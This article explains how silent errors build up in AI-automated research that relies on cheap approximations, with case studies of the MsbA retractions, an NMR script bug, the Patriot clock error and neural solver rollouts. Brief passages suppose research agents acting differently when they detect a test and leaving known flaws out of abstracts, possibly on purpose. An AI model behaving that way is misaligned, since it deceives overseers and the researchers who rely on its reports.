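# Silent error accumulation in AI-automated research that relies on cheap approximations

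## Where automated research uses approximations

A research agent is a language model that plans studies, runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help, using tools such as a code editor, a search engine and a computing cluster. Like human scientists, research agents usually rely on approximations that take fewer resources than the most accurate calculation or experiment available, and every approximation introduces some error. Some of these errors are silent, meaning that the checks in use do not detect them, and they can pass into every later study that relies on the result.

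Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to find a training method that makes a language model more honest. The agent takes results from forty papers without rerunning the experiments, which would need weeks of computing. Instead of trying all twenty candidate methods it lists, it uses a small statistical model fitted to earlier training runs to pick the most promising one. It tests that method on a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), although the laboratory cares about a model several hundred times larger. To see how the trained model behaves at work, the agent puts it in a mock office with invented emails, because a trial in a real company would be slow and risky. A second language model grades the answers for honesty, in place of people checking each one against the facts. The agent then reports that the method works, and a week later another agent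 reads the report and uses that method as its starting point.

At each of these points something cheap replaces a reference method: the slow, trusted calculation, experiment or judgement for which the approximation stands in.

Real systems have a similar structure. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, drafts the manuscript and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, with a 70 percent acceptance rate. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) added the final step, an archive where agent laboratories upload their reports and retrieve each other's. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) divides the work into five stages: reading the literature, forming a hypothesis and a plan, experimenting, reviewing, and reporting.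 It classifies today's pipelines as AI-executed and human-verified, because the systems are good at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating a result or abandoning a bad direction.

### Five kinds of substitute

A surrogate model is a fast model fitted to imitate a slower simulation or measurement. In physics it is often a neural network trained on a simulator's stored output. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations of fluids, exploding stars and other systems. One such network trains on it for 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), and can then predict the simulator's output without running the simulator. Surrogates can also imitate measurements. The same article cites tinyBenchmarks, which fits a statistical model of how hard each exam question is and uses it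 to estimate a language model's score on 14,000 questions from its answers to 100, with an error of about 2%. *EarlyEval* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by predicting from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed, so that the run can stop there.

A coarse simulation keeps the equations but drops detail. Simulators of weather or fluids divide space into a grid, and the reference method is the same simulation on a finer grid. Doubling the distance between grid points in all three directions leaves one eighth of the points. With many common methods, it also allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls to one sixteenth. A second doubling reduces it to 1/256. Anything smaller than the grid spacing, such as a small eddy, is either lost or approximated with a rough formula. The mock office is a coarse simulation in a looser sense, because it includes emails but no colleagues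 who phone to ask what is happening.

In a small-scale experiment, the researcher tries an idea on a smaller model, with less data or for less time than in the full-size run, which is the reference method. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of text it trains on, so a model one hundredth the size, trained on one hundredth of the text, needs about one ten-thousandth of the computing. Hugging Face estimates that training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million. ResearchGym, a benchmark in which agents do machine learning research, allows $10 in model fees and 12 to 24 hours on one GPU for each task. Agents mostly work near the lower end of this range. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week study in which most experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters.

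A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as a benchmark score stands in for honesty. Very often, a language model now assigns the score in place of the reference method, which is an expert's assessment or an actual test of the work. In PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate published machine learning papers, judging would cost about $830 per paper with a strong model (OpenAI's o1) and costs $66 with a smaller one (o3-mini), according to Hugging Face. For groups that cannot afford even that, OpenAI built a $10-per-paper version that grades the agent's code without running it, so code that looks right stands in for code that reproduces the paper's result. Judging can cost far less. Maier reports that a journal founded by one laboratory in the 936-agent study handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or under four cents each.

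The approximation that takes the least work is reusing an earlier result without rechecking it. The reference method is replication, and in PaperBench an agent's attempt to replicate one paper took about $400 in model fees and 12 hours on a GPU. In one AgentRxiv experiment, whose figures *XScientist* (2026) reports, an agent laboratory raised a small model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 70.2% to 78.2%. It retrieved five earlier agent reports and five papers from a public archive. Replicating all ten at PaperBench's price would have added about $4,000. Reuse can also be deliberate. Researchers who compare methods for designing neural networks look up results in NAS-Bench-101, a table of finished training runs that took more than 100 years of processor time to compute. This saves them between 1 and more than 100 GPU-hours per run, but an error in the table would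 reach all of them.

### Why agents rely on substitutes

By late 2026, research agents do a substantial share of the work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they still fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to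 3 times), and that AI doing research probably explains most of the increase.

AI models are worse at inventing research methods than at carrying them out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. The better model's technique achieved 15% of the published gain, after a correction for how much it slowed training.

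This research runs on scarce computing. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes ten thousand agents sharing one pool of processors, where the lead agents have to write proposals and win grants to get computing time. With computing this limited, an agent that used the reference method at every step could test very few ideas.

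Slow checks also fall behind the volume of results. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that writes papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. In that time, a single machine working at PaperBench's pace of 12 hours per paper would replicate 19. The comparison is rough because PaperBench uses prominent conference papers, which may be harder to replicate, but even a large correction would leave a gap. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that people will be able to replicate only a fraction of what such pipelines produce. More machines would help, though replication does not always settle whether a result is correct. In the ten-thousand-agent population, one laboratory reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computing, and the laboratories that tested the claim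 do not yet agree on it.

### What shortened benchmarks save

Benchmarks offer the clearest figures on what an approximation saves and loses, because researchers can run both the short and full versions and compare them. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* for HELM, a broad test of language models with 65,000 questions in 16 groups. Evaluating one model on HELM can cost over $10,000 or take 4,000 GPU-hours. The team took the results of 37 models, drew 1,000 random samples of questions, and counted how often models changed places in the ranking.

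On HELM, a benchmark for language models, a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as the whole set. A procedure that tests every model with little computation, and uses more only for those near the top, cut the total computation by a factor of up to 200 and changed the order only slightly. Dropping whole scenarios instead of individual questions, however, made the ranking unreliable. Even with every question included, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, so HELM could not reliably identify the best model.

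These savings shrink as benchmarks come closer to real research, as figures collected by Hugging Face show.

| What the benchmark tests | Example and cost of one evaluation | Largest saving that keeps the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to fixed questions | HELM, $85 to $10,926 in model fees | 100 to 200 times |
| Agents on tasks with many steps | GAIA, $7.80 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Agents that train models | MLE-Bench, about $5,500 | about none |

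The middle row is based on *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the information that one attempt gives about its ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero for tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

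Ndzomga then tested how well a reduced benchmark ranks agents and predicts their scores on the full one. With the best methods of choosing tasks, the correlation between the short and full rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Even for agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds (the software around a model that handles its tools and memory), nine out of ten pairs were in the right order. The predicted scores were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the scaffold was unfamiliar, and on one benchmark it dropped below zero. So a short benchmark can show which of two agents is better but still predict poorly how often either one fails. The ranking is usually enough for choosing a product, but safety decisions often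 depend on the failure rate.

All computational science depends on approximation, from the rounding of numbers inside a computer to the grid of a climate model, and an error does no harm if somebody knows how large it can be and the decision leaves room for it. A two-point error on an exam could change the ranking of two models that are one point apart, but not of two that are ten points apart. Finding out how large an error is usually requires checking against a reference from time to time. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) gives an example from a physics laboratory run by agents. The first experiment agreed with their theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive, changed the protocol and ran the experiment again, and this time the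 agreement met their criteria.

### Alignment research and its proxies

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, including in untested situations. In automated alignment research, agents do part of this work. The field often has no reference method, whereas other fields have one that takes a lot of resources to use.

Honesty, for example, cannot be measured directly. A researcher can check whether a model's statement is true, but an honest model can be mistaken and a dishonest one can say true things. Other behaviour that worries researchers may be very rare, or may appear only when a system has real power to do damage, and it would be irresponsible to give a system that power for a test. A model may also act differently when it detects signs of a test. Some of the systems that matter most do not exist yet, so experiments have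 to use present-day models, often small ones.

Researchers therefore count lies on a fixed set of questions, have a judge model grade responses, or record what a model does in a mock office. These measures are reasonable, and some have more accurate alternatives that take more resources. Anyone who shortens an honesty test, for example, can run the full test to see how much accuracy was lost. But the full test is also a proxy for honesty, and nobody can measure the error from that approximation this way.

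## What makes an error silent

An error is silent when the checks in use do not flag it and the next user cannot see it in what normally comes with the result, such as a number, a summary or a data file. It can be silent even if a check that nobody ran would have found it in a minute, or if someone could have found it by investigating further. The same mistake can therefore be obvious in one laboratory and silent in another.

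Suppose the agent in the honesty study writes a script that turns 1,000 graded answers into a score, but the script drops every answer above a certain length, and the long answers contain most of the lies. This error is silent because the script finishes, the score looks normal, and a second run gives the same inflated figure. If the script instead crashed because it could not find a file, the agent would have no score, so the failure would be obvious. Random noise, such as a score of 71% on one run and 73% on the next, shows up on repetition and shrinks when the agent averages many runs, but it is silent to readers if the agent reports only one run and gives no spread. If a shortened test has a stated accuracy of within two points, readers can allow for the approximation error. Graders may also disagree about whether an evasive answer is dishonest, but that is a disputed judgement, with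 no agreed right answer for the score to miss.

Readers are no more aware of a deliberately concealed flaw than of an honest mistake, but somebody knows about the concealed one. Asking questions or reading the working notes may reveal it, although a person or agent who is hiding something can also work around the checks. An honest mistake does not adapt to checks, but asking the author about it achieves little because the author believes the result.

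Language models that write research code can easily make such mistakes. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, warns that their bugs may produce wrong results without any obvious failure. Mo cites Tambon and colleagues, who found 35% of model-written code less robust than human code and traced over 90% of the deficiencies to missing conditional checks. These checks stop the program or warn the user when an input is not as expected. Without them, the program keeps running and returns a number. Human programmers leave out such checks too, and investigators have reconstructed two cases from ordinary science in detail.

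### The Chang retractions

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang and Christopher Roth of the Scripps Research Institute published a structure of MsbA, a membrane protein from the bacterium *E. coli*. MsbA belongs to the ABC transporters, a large family of proteins that carry substances across cell membranes, including some that pump drugs out of cancer cells. By the end of 2005 Chang's group had also published two structures of MsbA from other bacteria and two of an unrelated transporter, EmrE. All five structures were wrong, and the group retracted them in 2006 and 2007.

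The group used X-ray crystallography, in which a protein crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots. A detector records each spot's brightness but not its phase (the position of the wave in its cycle), which is needed to compute a map of where the atoms are. One way to recover the phases is to soak heavy atoms such as mercury into the crystal. These create small differences in brightness between paired spots that would otherwise match, and the size and sign of each difference help determine the phases.

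A program in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of every pair when it converted the data, so each difference kept its size but changed its sign. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains why this did not ruin the map. Crystallographers also use the differences to locate the heavy atoms, and the differences always allow two mirror-image arrangements. Crystallographers try both and keep the one that gives a readable map.

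| Sign of the differences | True heavy-atom positions | Mirror-image positions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | readable map of the protein | unreadable map |
| Flipped | unreadable map | readable map, but a mirror image |

Jeffrey deliberately reversed the sign in good data from two other proteins and ran standard software to see whether the error would show. The maps were as clear as those from the correct data, and the quality statistics were almost indistinguishable because they depend on the size of the differences.

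A mirror-image map should still look wrong to a crystallographer, since the helices in proteins nearly always twist one way. In Jeffrey's sharper test case, at a resolution of 1.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), only mirror-image amino acids would fit the map. The first MsbA map had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms, at which helices look much like plain cylinders and it is very hard to see which way they twist. Chang's group fitted a protein with normal handedness into the mirrored map and, where the map had gaps, joined some of the helices in the wrong order.

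The group had a free R factor showing that the finished model fitted the data badly. To compute this figure, crystallographers set aside some of their measurements, fit the model to the rest and calculate how badly it predicts the ones they held back, so lower is better. The single MsbA model's free R factor was near the top of the range for structures of similar resolution, which ran from 22% to 45%. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 overlapping copies of the protein at once. The free R factor fell by seven points, but the gap between the fit to the data in use and the fit to the held-back data widened from 7 to 11 points, a sign that the extra copies were fitting noise. Two other choices also made the free R factor look better. The group discarded weak measurements, and it picked the held-back set at random from a crystal with several near-identical copies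 of the protein, so the two sets were not independent. *And the second shall be first* (Petsko, 2007) quotes the retraction letter, which admits that the procedure gave "reasonable refinement values for the wrong structures".

The first paper stood for more than five years. According to Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, other papers had cited the five 729 times. A citation does not show that a study depended on the structures, but Petsko knew of a researcher who lost a grant because his biochemical data disagreed with them, and of others who could not publish. David Clarke of the University of Toronto recalled that grant panels gave such applicants "a rough time", in an interview with *Science* reproduced in *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007).

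Some specialists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". *A Tale of Two Transporters* (Stephan, 2003) reported that the first structures of ABC transporters did not agree with each other. *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) notes that an electron microscopy structure of EmrE had been available for comparison since 2003, and that both of Chang's later structures were completely different from it.

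In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher finally exposed the error by publishing a better structure of a related protein, at a resolution of 3.0 ångströms. It agreed with the biochemical evidence and conflicted with the MsbA structure. Chang then traced the fault to the conversion program, which he had inherited from another laboratory. Readers could not have traced it. A crystallographer who signed as Dima pointed out on a specialist mailing list that the methods section of the 2001 paper named only standard software. On the same list, Terwilliger argued that others could have found the problem if the group had deposited the paired measurements.

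### The chemistry script

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published about 1,000 lines of scripts to help chemists identify molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). In this technique, atoms in a magnetic field respond at frequencies that depend on their surroundings. Chemists express each frequency as a chemical shift, in parts per million (ppm). To identify a molecule, they calculate the shifts for each candidate and compare them with the measured shifts.

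A flexible molecule takes several shapes, each with its own shifts. The calculation averages these shifts, giving more weight to lower-energy shapes because the molecule spends more time in them. The energies and shifts were in separate sets of files, which the script had to match. A thread on a Python programming forum, also titled *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, gives a simplified version of what went wrong. The script asked the computer for a list of each kind of file and paired the files by their position in the lists. This works if both lists are in alphabetical order. Some operating systems return them that way and others do not, and the script had been tested on one that did.

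Suppose a molecule has two shapes, with chemical shifts of 170 and 180 ppm, and spends 90% of its time in the first. The correct average is 0.9 × 170 + 0.1 × 180 = 171 ppm. If the script swaps the two shapes' energies, it also swaps their weights and computes 0.1 × 170 + 0.9 × 180 = 179 ppm. This wrong answer still looks plausible because a weighted average always lies between its inputs.

In 2019, Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, was rechecking calculations by Philip Williams's group, which was trying to identify compounds from cyanobacteria that might work against cancer. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* reports that Luo's values did not match the earlier ones, and that when students ran the same code on their own computers, the answers depended on the operating system. In one test described in Computing's *Programming error in a particular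 set of Python scripts*, Windows 10 and an older version of macOS returned the correct value of 173.2, a newer macOS returned 172.7, and Ubuntu, a version of Linux, returned 172.4.

These differences are small, but each of Williams's compounds had eight possible arrangements that NMR can hardly distinguish. Chemistry World adds that other molecules could have much larger errors, because the script could mismatch any two shapes. A wrong identification could lead other chemists to make and test the wrong compound.

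The faulty script had circulated for five years, and nobody knows how many results it changed. By then 158 studies had cited the 2014 paper, but some never ran the script, and those that ran it on a system that sorts its files got correct answers. Papers rarely state the operating system, so readers cannot tell which results may be wrong. According to ChemistryViews, the Hawaiʻi team's corrected version sorts the files and warns users of potential problems.

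### Boundary cases

A coarse model's error is not silent if its error bars are accurate, however wide they are. Suppose a weather model predicts 40 millimetres of rain, plus or minus 15. The reader knows the forecast could be badly wrong. If an agent then copies the 40 into a flood calculation without the 15, the error is silent from that step on. An error can also become silent when someone uses the model outside the conditions in which its makers measured the error. For example, an error bar for Ndzomga's shortened benchmarks would have been too narrow for unfamiliar agents if it had been based on familiar ones.

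Research agents sometimes record a flaw in a log but don't correct it or mention it in the abstract. Whether that flaw is silent depends on the reader. An auditor who opens the log will find it, but to another agent that retrieves only the abstract, the flaw is as silent as one that nobody noticed. Whether the first agent left it out by accident or on purpose makes no difference to the second, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the first agent again.

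Two errors can also cancel. Say a judge model overstates honesty by five points, while the test questions are harder than real conversations and lower the score by five. The final score is right, but it hides the errors in the two intermediate results behind it. If a laboratory later installs an accurate judge, the score drops five points below the truth and the new judge appears to be at fault. Anyone who reuses the old judge on questions as hard as real conversations gets a score five points too high. In Chang's case, the two reversals cancelled only in part. With the sign flipped and the heavy atoms in their true positions, the map would have been unreadable and the group would have had to look for the cause. Because the atoms were in mirror-image positions instead, the map was readable but still wrong.

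In the hardest case, an error goes unnoticed because no expert checks for it, though any expert who did would see it. On Python's bug tracker (2019), the developer Brandt Bucher admitted first thinking that the chemistry error was the scientists' "own fault", since the manual documented the file order well. (The forum thread describes the manual as somewhat ambiguous before 2016, two years after the script came out.) The code was public, and an experienced Python programmer who read the right lines might have spotted the risk at once. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent example, an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Anyone could have looked these references up, but the authors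 and several reviewers missed them all.

An error that people miss through carelessness is still silent, because the definition concerns what they know about a result, not whether they are to blame. A user who relies on an invented reference is misled even if a search would have exposed it. The remedy is different, however, because a laboratory can catch such errors by assigning someone to look for them, without any new method.

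### Conditions that keep an error silent

Both errors went unnoticed because the output looked plausible. Whether a wrong output looks plausible depends on the size of the error and on how much detail the output shows. A flipped sign that would have been hard to miss at 1.8 ångströms was nearly invisible at 4.5, and a single averaged shift did not show which files had gone into it. Approximations often produce less detail than the reference method, which leaves fewer places for an error to show.

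The checks in both cases also tested the form of the result more than its value. The chemistry script ran to the end and returned a number in the right units. The free R factor is a much better check because it measures agreement with data, but the group's choices had weakened it enough for a wrong model to pass. Jeffrey concludes that getting the figure into the "publishable range" seems to have mattered more than carefully examining how the model fitted the map. Bhave and colleagues want AI-written simulation code tested on problems with known answers, the basis of verification and validation, because the code then either reproduces the answer within a set tolerance or fails.

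Researchers rarely have a known answer to check a result against. The chemistry error was found as soon as a second computer gave a different value for the same quantity, but rerunning the script on the first machine would probably have repeated the mistake. Most of the evidence against the MsbA structure was indirect, and a reader could attribute a mismatch between two different proteins to a real difference between them. Even a direct comparison can mislead if the people who built the model already knew what it should resemble. Part of MsbA is similar to a protein whose structure was known. For the *Salmonella* version of MsbA, Jeffrey found that the wrong structure matched that protein slightly more closely than the corrected structure did, possibly because Chang's group already knew of the similarity.

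Hope did not visibly affect the chemistry case, where nobody had a reason to prefer 172.4 to 173.2. It probably did affect the MsbA case, though that judgement is made in hindsight. Jeffrey thinks the potential impact of the structures outweighed concern about their accuracy. Petsko blames the race to publish first, since no structural biologist would ordinarily settle for a resolution of 4.5 ångströms. Such motives would also help explain why the EmrE papers appeared when a conflicting structure had already been published.

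An inverted map can be caught quickly. In February 2013 another group published a structure of a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium through cell membranes. Their map's contrast was reversed, so they interpreted the background as protein. Retraction Watch's *Rapid response* (2013) reports that a Nobel laureate spotted the error, and the group retracted the paper within six weeks.

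## How errors grow from step to step

An uncaught error becomes part of the next step's input. That step may shrink the error, pass it on unchanged or magnify it, and it usually adds an error of its own. The easiest case to calculate is what researchers call a rollout, in which a surrogate model runs repeatedly on its own output. Suppose a surrogate predicts the weather one hour ahead. A ten-day forecast takes 240 runs, and every run after the first uses the previous prediction as input instead of observed weather.

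### The error recurrence

Let *e*(*n*) be the error after *n* steps, meaning the distance between the predicted state and the true one. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs*, split the error after the next step into two parts by considering what the surrogate would have predicted from the true state. The gap between that prediction and the actual one comes entirely from the wrong input. The gap between that prediction and the truth is the surrogate's own one-step error. If a single step multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most *L*, and the one-step error is at most *ε*, then

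*e*(*n* + 1) ≤ *L* × *e*(*n*) + *ε*

Starting from a correct state, the error is at most *ε* after one step, *ε*(1 + *L*) after two and *ε*(1 + *L* + *L*²) after three. This is a geometric series, and its sum is the closed form that Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, use for neural surrogates:

*e*(*n*) ≤ *ε* × (*L*ⁿ − 1) / (*L* − 1)

When *L* is 1, all the terms are equal and the sum is *n* × *ε*. With a one-step error of 0.001, the limits are as follows.

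| Steps | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.00995 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 100 | just under 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

With *L* = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the inherited error. The total levels off at 0.01, where the amount removed equals the 0.001 that each step adds. With *L* = 1.05, each step adds 5% to the inherited error, and after 100 steps the limit is 2,600 times the one-step error.

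All three surrogates look the same after one step, and after ten their limits still differ by only a factor of two, so a laboratory that tests a surrogate over a few steps learns little about how it will behave over a hundred. When *L* is 1.05, the error doubles about every 14 steps, so halving the one-step error delays any given large error by only about 14 steps.

The formula gives an upper limit, and real errors are often smaller. *L* is the largest magnification at any state, and most states may magnify differences less. Errors in different directions also partly cancel. In a system that stays within fixed bounds, such as the weather, a reasonable surrogate's error stops growing once the prediction is about as far from the truth as a randomly chosen state.

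In chaotic systems, *L* has to be above 1. Two almost identical states move apart exponentially, at a rate called the leading Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, so a time step of length Δ*t* multiplies a small difference by about e^(*λ*Δ*t*). If differences double every ten steps, for example, this factor is about 1.07. An accurate surrogate has to reproduce this divergence, because a model that kept two such states together would be wrong about at least one of them. It therefore magnifies its own errors at the same rate, and Sankaran and colleagues conclude that training cannot reduce *L* below that factor. They suggest that a coarser model could partly avoid this limit. By leaving out the fine detail where differences grow fastest, it would have a smaller effective *L*, but it would predict the next step less accurately.

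The same idea applies loosely to research steps that are not simulations. Averaging one wrong score with nine correct ones shrinks the error to a tenth, and copying the score into a table leaves the error unchanged. Subtraction can magnify the relative error. Suppose an agent measures an honesty score of 70 before training and 72 after, but a faulty script made the second score one point too low. The second score is off by only about 1.4%, but the agent reports an improvement of two points instead of three, which is off by a third.

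### Random and systematic errors

When *L* is 1, a hundred errors of 0.001 add up to 0.1 only if they all have the same sign. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, many of them cancel. The squares of their typical sizes add up, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and after 10,000 steps it is 0.1 instead of 10.

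A small systematic error can therefore overtake a larger random one. If the random error in each step is ten times the systematic error, the two contribute equally after 100 steps, and the systematic error contributes more after that. The systematic error is also harder to notice because it shifts every run by the same amount.

A missile defence system failed in this way during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

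The Patriot computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer cut off the digits that did not fit, so the converted time fell short by about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. Skeel notes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the total error was proportional to the time on the clock.

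| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot looked for the missile only in a small area around the predicted position. Officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once this area had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. If each of the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours had been as likely to run fast as slow, by the same amount, the typical error would have been about 0.0002 seconds, and the search area would have moved by less than half a metre.

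The designers had expected the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft much slower than a Scud. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not connect them, because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The error grew linearly, so one multiplication would have shown that the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed other users were not running their systems for that long.

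They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Rebooting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

### Long runs of neural solvers

A clock error that grows linearly is easy to predict once somebody measures it. Errors in rollouts of neural solvers, surrogates that advance a physical simulation step by step, are harder to predict because *L* depends on the system and the solver. Several groups measured these rollouts in 2026 and found that one-step accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy over a long run.

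Shikhman and Gilbertie (2026) report the clearest reversal in *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs*. They trained three kinds of network on turbulent flows of magnetised fluid from The Well, the collection of simulations described earlier, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They used a U-Net, a standard image-processing network that works mostly on local patterns; a Fourier neural operator, which represents the flow as a sum of waves; and a network they designed themselves. The errors below are relative, so a value of 1 means that the error is as large as the true field.

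| Network | Error after one step | Mean error over the run | Error at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.209 | 0.608 | 0.899 |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.405 | 0.510 | 0.625 |
| Shikhman and Gilbertie's design | 0.388 | 0.486 | 0.591 |

The U-Net's error on a single step was about half that of the other two solvers, but it more than quadrupled during the run, while theirs grew by about 50%. By the end, the U-Net had by far the largest error. A laboratory that chose its solver by one-step error would have picked the worst of the three for long simulations.

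Shikhman and Gilbertie attribute their network's stability to its structure. Magnetic field lines never begin or end, and their network preserves this property each time it updates the field. This probably explains only part of the result, because the Fourier network has no such rule built in and also performed much better than the U-Net.

### What slows the growth

A simpler experiment gives stronger evidence for building physical laws into a solver. In *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) simulated electrons and ions moving along a line between two walls that neither can cross, so the total charge has to stay constant. One network predicted the next state directly. The other solver divided the line into cells and calculated how many particles crossed each boundary, using a small network only to adjust these flows. Whatever left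 one cell entered its neighbour, so the total charge could not change.

In the main experiment, the direct network's mean squared error was 0.0000003 after one step and rose to 42 over rollouts of up to 128 steps. For the electron density, which starts close to 1, the typical error was about 9. The conserving solver's mean squared error over the same rollouts was less than 0.00000001. Across 64 settings, the conserving solver had the lower error over long runs in 60 but the lower one-step error in only 19.

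Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the direct network. Recalculating the electric field from the predicted charges at every step reduced the long-run error from 42 to 25, and training the network on four-step rollouts reduced it to 27. Correcting the total charge after every step raised the error to 67. The correction spread the missing charge evenly along the line, which put some of it in the wrong place. This distorted the electric field, which then moved the particles wrongly. Anyone who monitored only the total charge would have missed the error, because the correction made that total almost perfect.

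The conserving solver had an advantage in this comparison because the simulator that produced the reference data used nearly the same scheme. The solver was even more accurate with its neural network switched off, so the experiment supports conservation but provides little support for learned corrections. The direct network was sometimes more accurate. In the setting with the deepest networks, it had the lower error both after one step and over the long run, although its total charge still drifted.

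Another remedy is to train on long runs. A surrogate usually learns from correct inputs and then has to work from its own imperfect outputs. Training it on rollouts instead also penalises the errors that appear several steps later. Sankaran and colleagues found that this made their models worse at predicting the next step. In the recurrence, the training raises *ε* to reduce *L*. On a data set of sound waves, where *L* can be 1 or less, their model with 9.5 million parameters had less than half the long-run error of Walrus, a model with 1.2 billion. On convection, the churning of a fluid heated from below, small differences grow too fast for this to work, and the rollouts of both their models diverged.

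A user can also control how far the solver advances at a time. The solver in *DiffusionRollout* (Yoo, Koo and colleagues, 2026) takes four past states and predicts the next six. Accepting all six means fewer runs of the network, and so fewer new errors, but the later predictions are less reliable and become the input for the next run. Accepting only the nearest one gives better inputs but needs six times as many runs. The solver can produce different predictions from the same input, so the method draws several and measures their spread. It keeps the predictions up to the furthest one whose spread is below a set tolerance, discards the rest and continues from there. On four test equations, the spread correlated strongly with the true error, and the method made long forecasts more accurate without retraining. However, if the network has learned a systematic error, all the samples may contain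 it, so they can agree and still be wrong.

Changing the space the solver works in can also slow the growth of errors. Zhang and colleagues compress the physical state into a smaller set of numbers, advance those numbers, and convert back only when a user wants to see the result. When they lengthened the run from 120 to 600 steps on a standard equation for a simple flow, the ordinary solvers' errors grew at an increasing rate, while their method's errors grew roughly linearly. The method still computes each compressed state from the previous one, so errors follow the same kind of recurrence, but with a smaller magnification factor if the compressed dynamics are smooth enough.

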